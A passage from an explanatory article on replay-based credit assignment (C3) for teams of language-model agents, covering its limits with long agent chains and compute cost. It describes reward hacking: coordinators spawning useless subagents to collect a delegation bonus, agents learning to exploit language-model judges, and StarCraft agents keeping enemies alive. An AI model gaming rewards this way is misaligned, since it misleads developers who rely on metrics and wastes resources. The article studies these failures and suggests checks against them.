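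It is less clear whether C3 would work for large teams. Chen and colleagues split the replays into two halves and checked whether both ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for the two-agent team, 0.16 for a chain of three agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The decline wasn't steady, since the correlation was 0.46 for a process with four turns. In the chain of ten, the first message made almost no difference to the final answer, so there was little for C3 to measure.

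Replaying also takes more computation as tasks get longer. If a run had 1,500 sequential steps, replaying the rest of it once after each step would add about 1.1 million steps. For runs this long, Zhang suggests either training a model to predict the results of replays, which would bring back the errors that C3 avoids, or estimating those results by reweighting runs the team has already completed.

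Replays can also help developers choose instructions for a team without retraining it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses replays to write better prompts, and credits an agent for seeking information only if doing so improves the later result by more than the agent gives up.

Like other learned credit methods, C3 can't fix a faulty reward. If the reward includes a bonus for starting subagents, C3 will give credit to a message that starts 20 subagents that do no work, because that message did increase the reward.

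### Where the comparison with football breaks down

Starting a subagent and winning the ball both often come before success, and an agent can learn to do either for its own sake. In serial collapse, an agent doesn't learn to delegate because its early attempts fail, much as an attacker might never learn to pass because early passes fail.

But a language model can often do much of the task alone before team training begins, while an untrained football agent can do almost nothing. This makes empty parallelism, where a coordinator starts useless subagents, harder to notice. The StarCraft agents that kept their enemies alive stopped winning, so the problem showed in their win rate. A coordinator with useless subagents might still answer correctly by itself, so accuracy would stay high while computing costs rose.

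Developers therefore need to measure what the subagents add. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as coordinators, separately records how many subagents run at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This doesn't show that Moonshot's bonus caused empty parallelism, because the benchmark didn't compare models trained with and without it. A more direct check would be to blank out the subagents' answers and see whether the final result gets worse, much like replacing a footballer with a stationary player.

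The final result can also be much harder to check. A simulator can detect whether the ball crossed the line, and a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, but no such test can establish whether a long research report is accurate, complete and useful. For general tasks, Moonshot uses language models as judges and varies their scoring instructions to make the judges harder to exploit. The judge's score is itself a proxy, so the team can still learn to exploit it even if the developer fades out every bonus.

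Replays have a similar limit. A football simulator can restore every player's position, and a text record can restore everything an agent read, but the text record can't restore a website that has since changed or undo an email that an agent has sent. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't apply when something outside the record affects what happens next, which is the case for many of the tasks that companies want to give to teams of agents.
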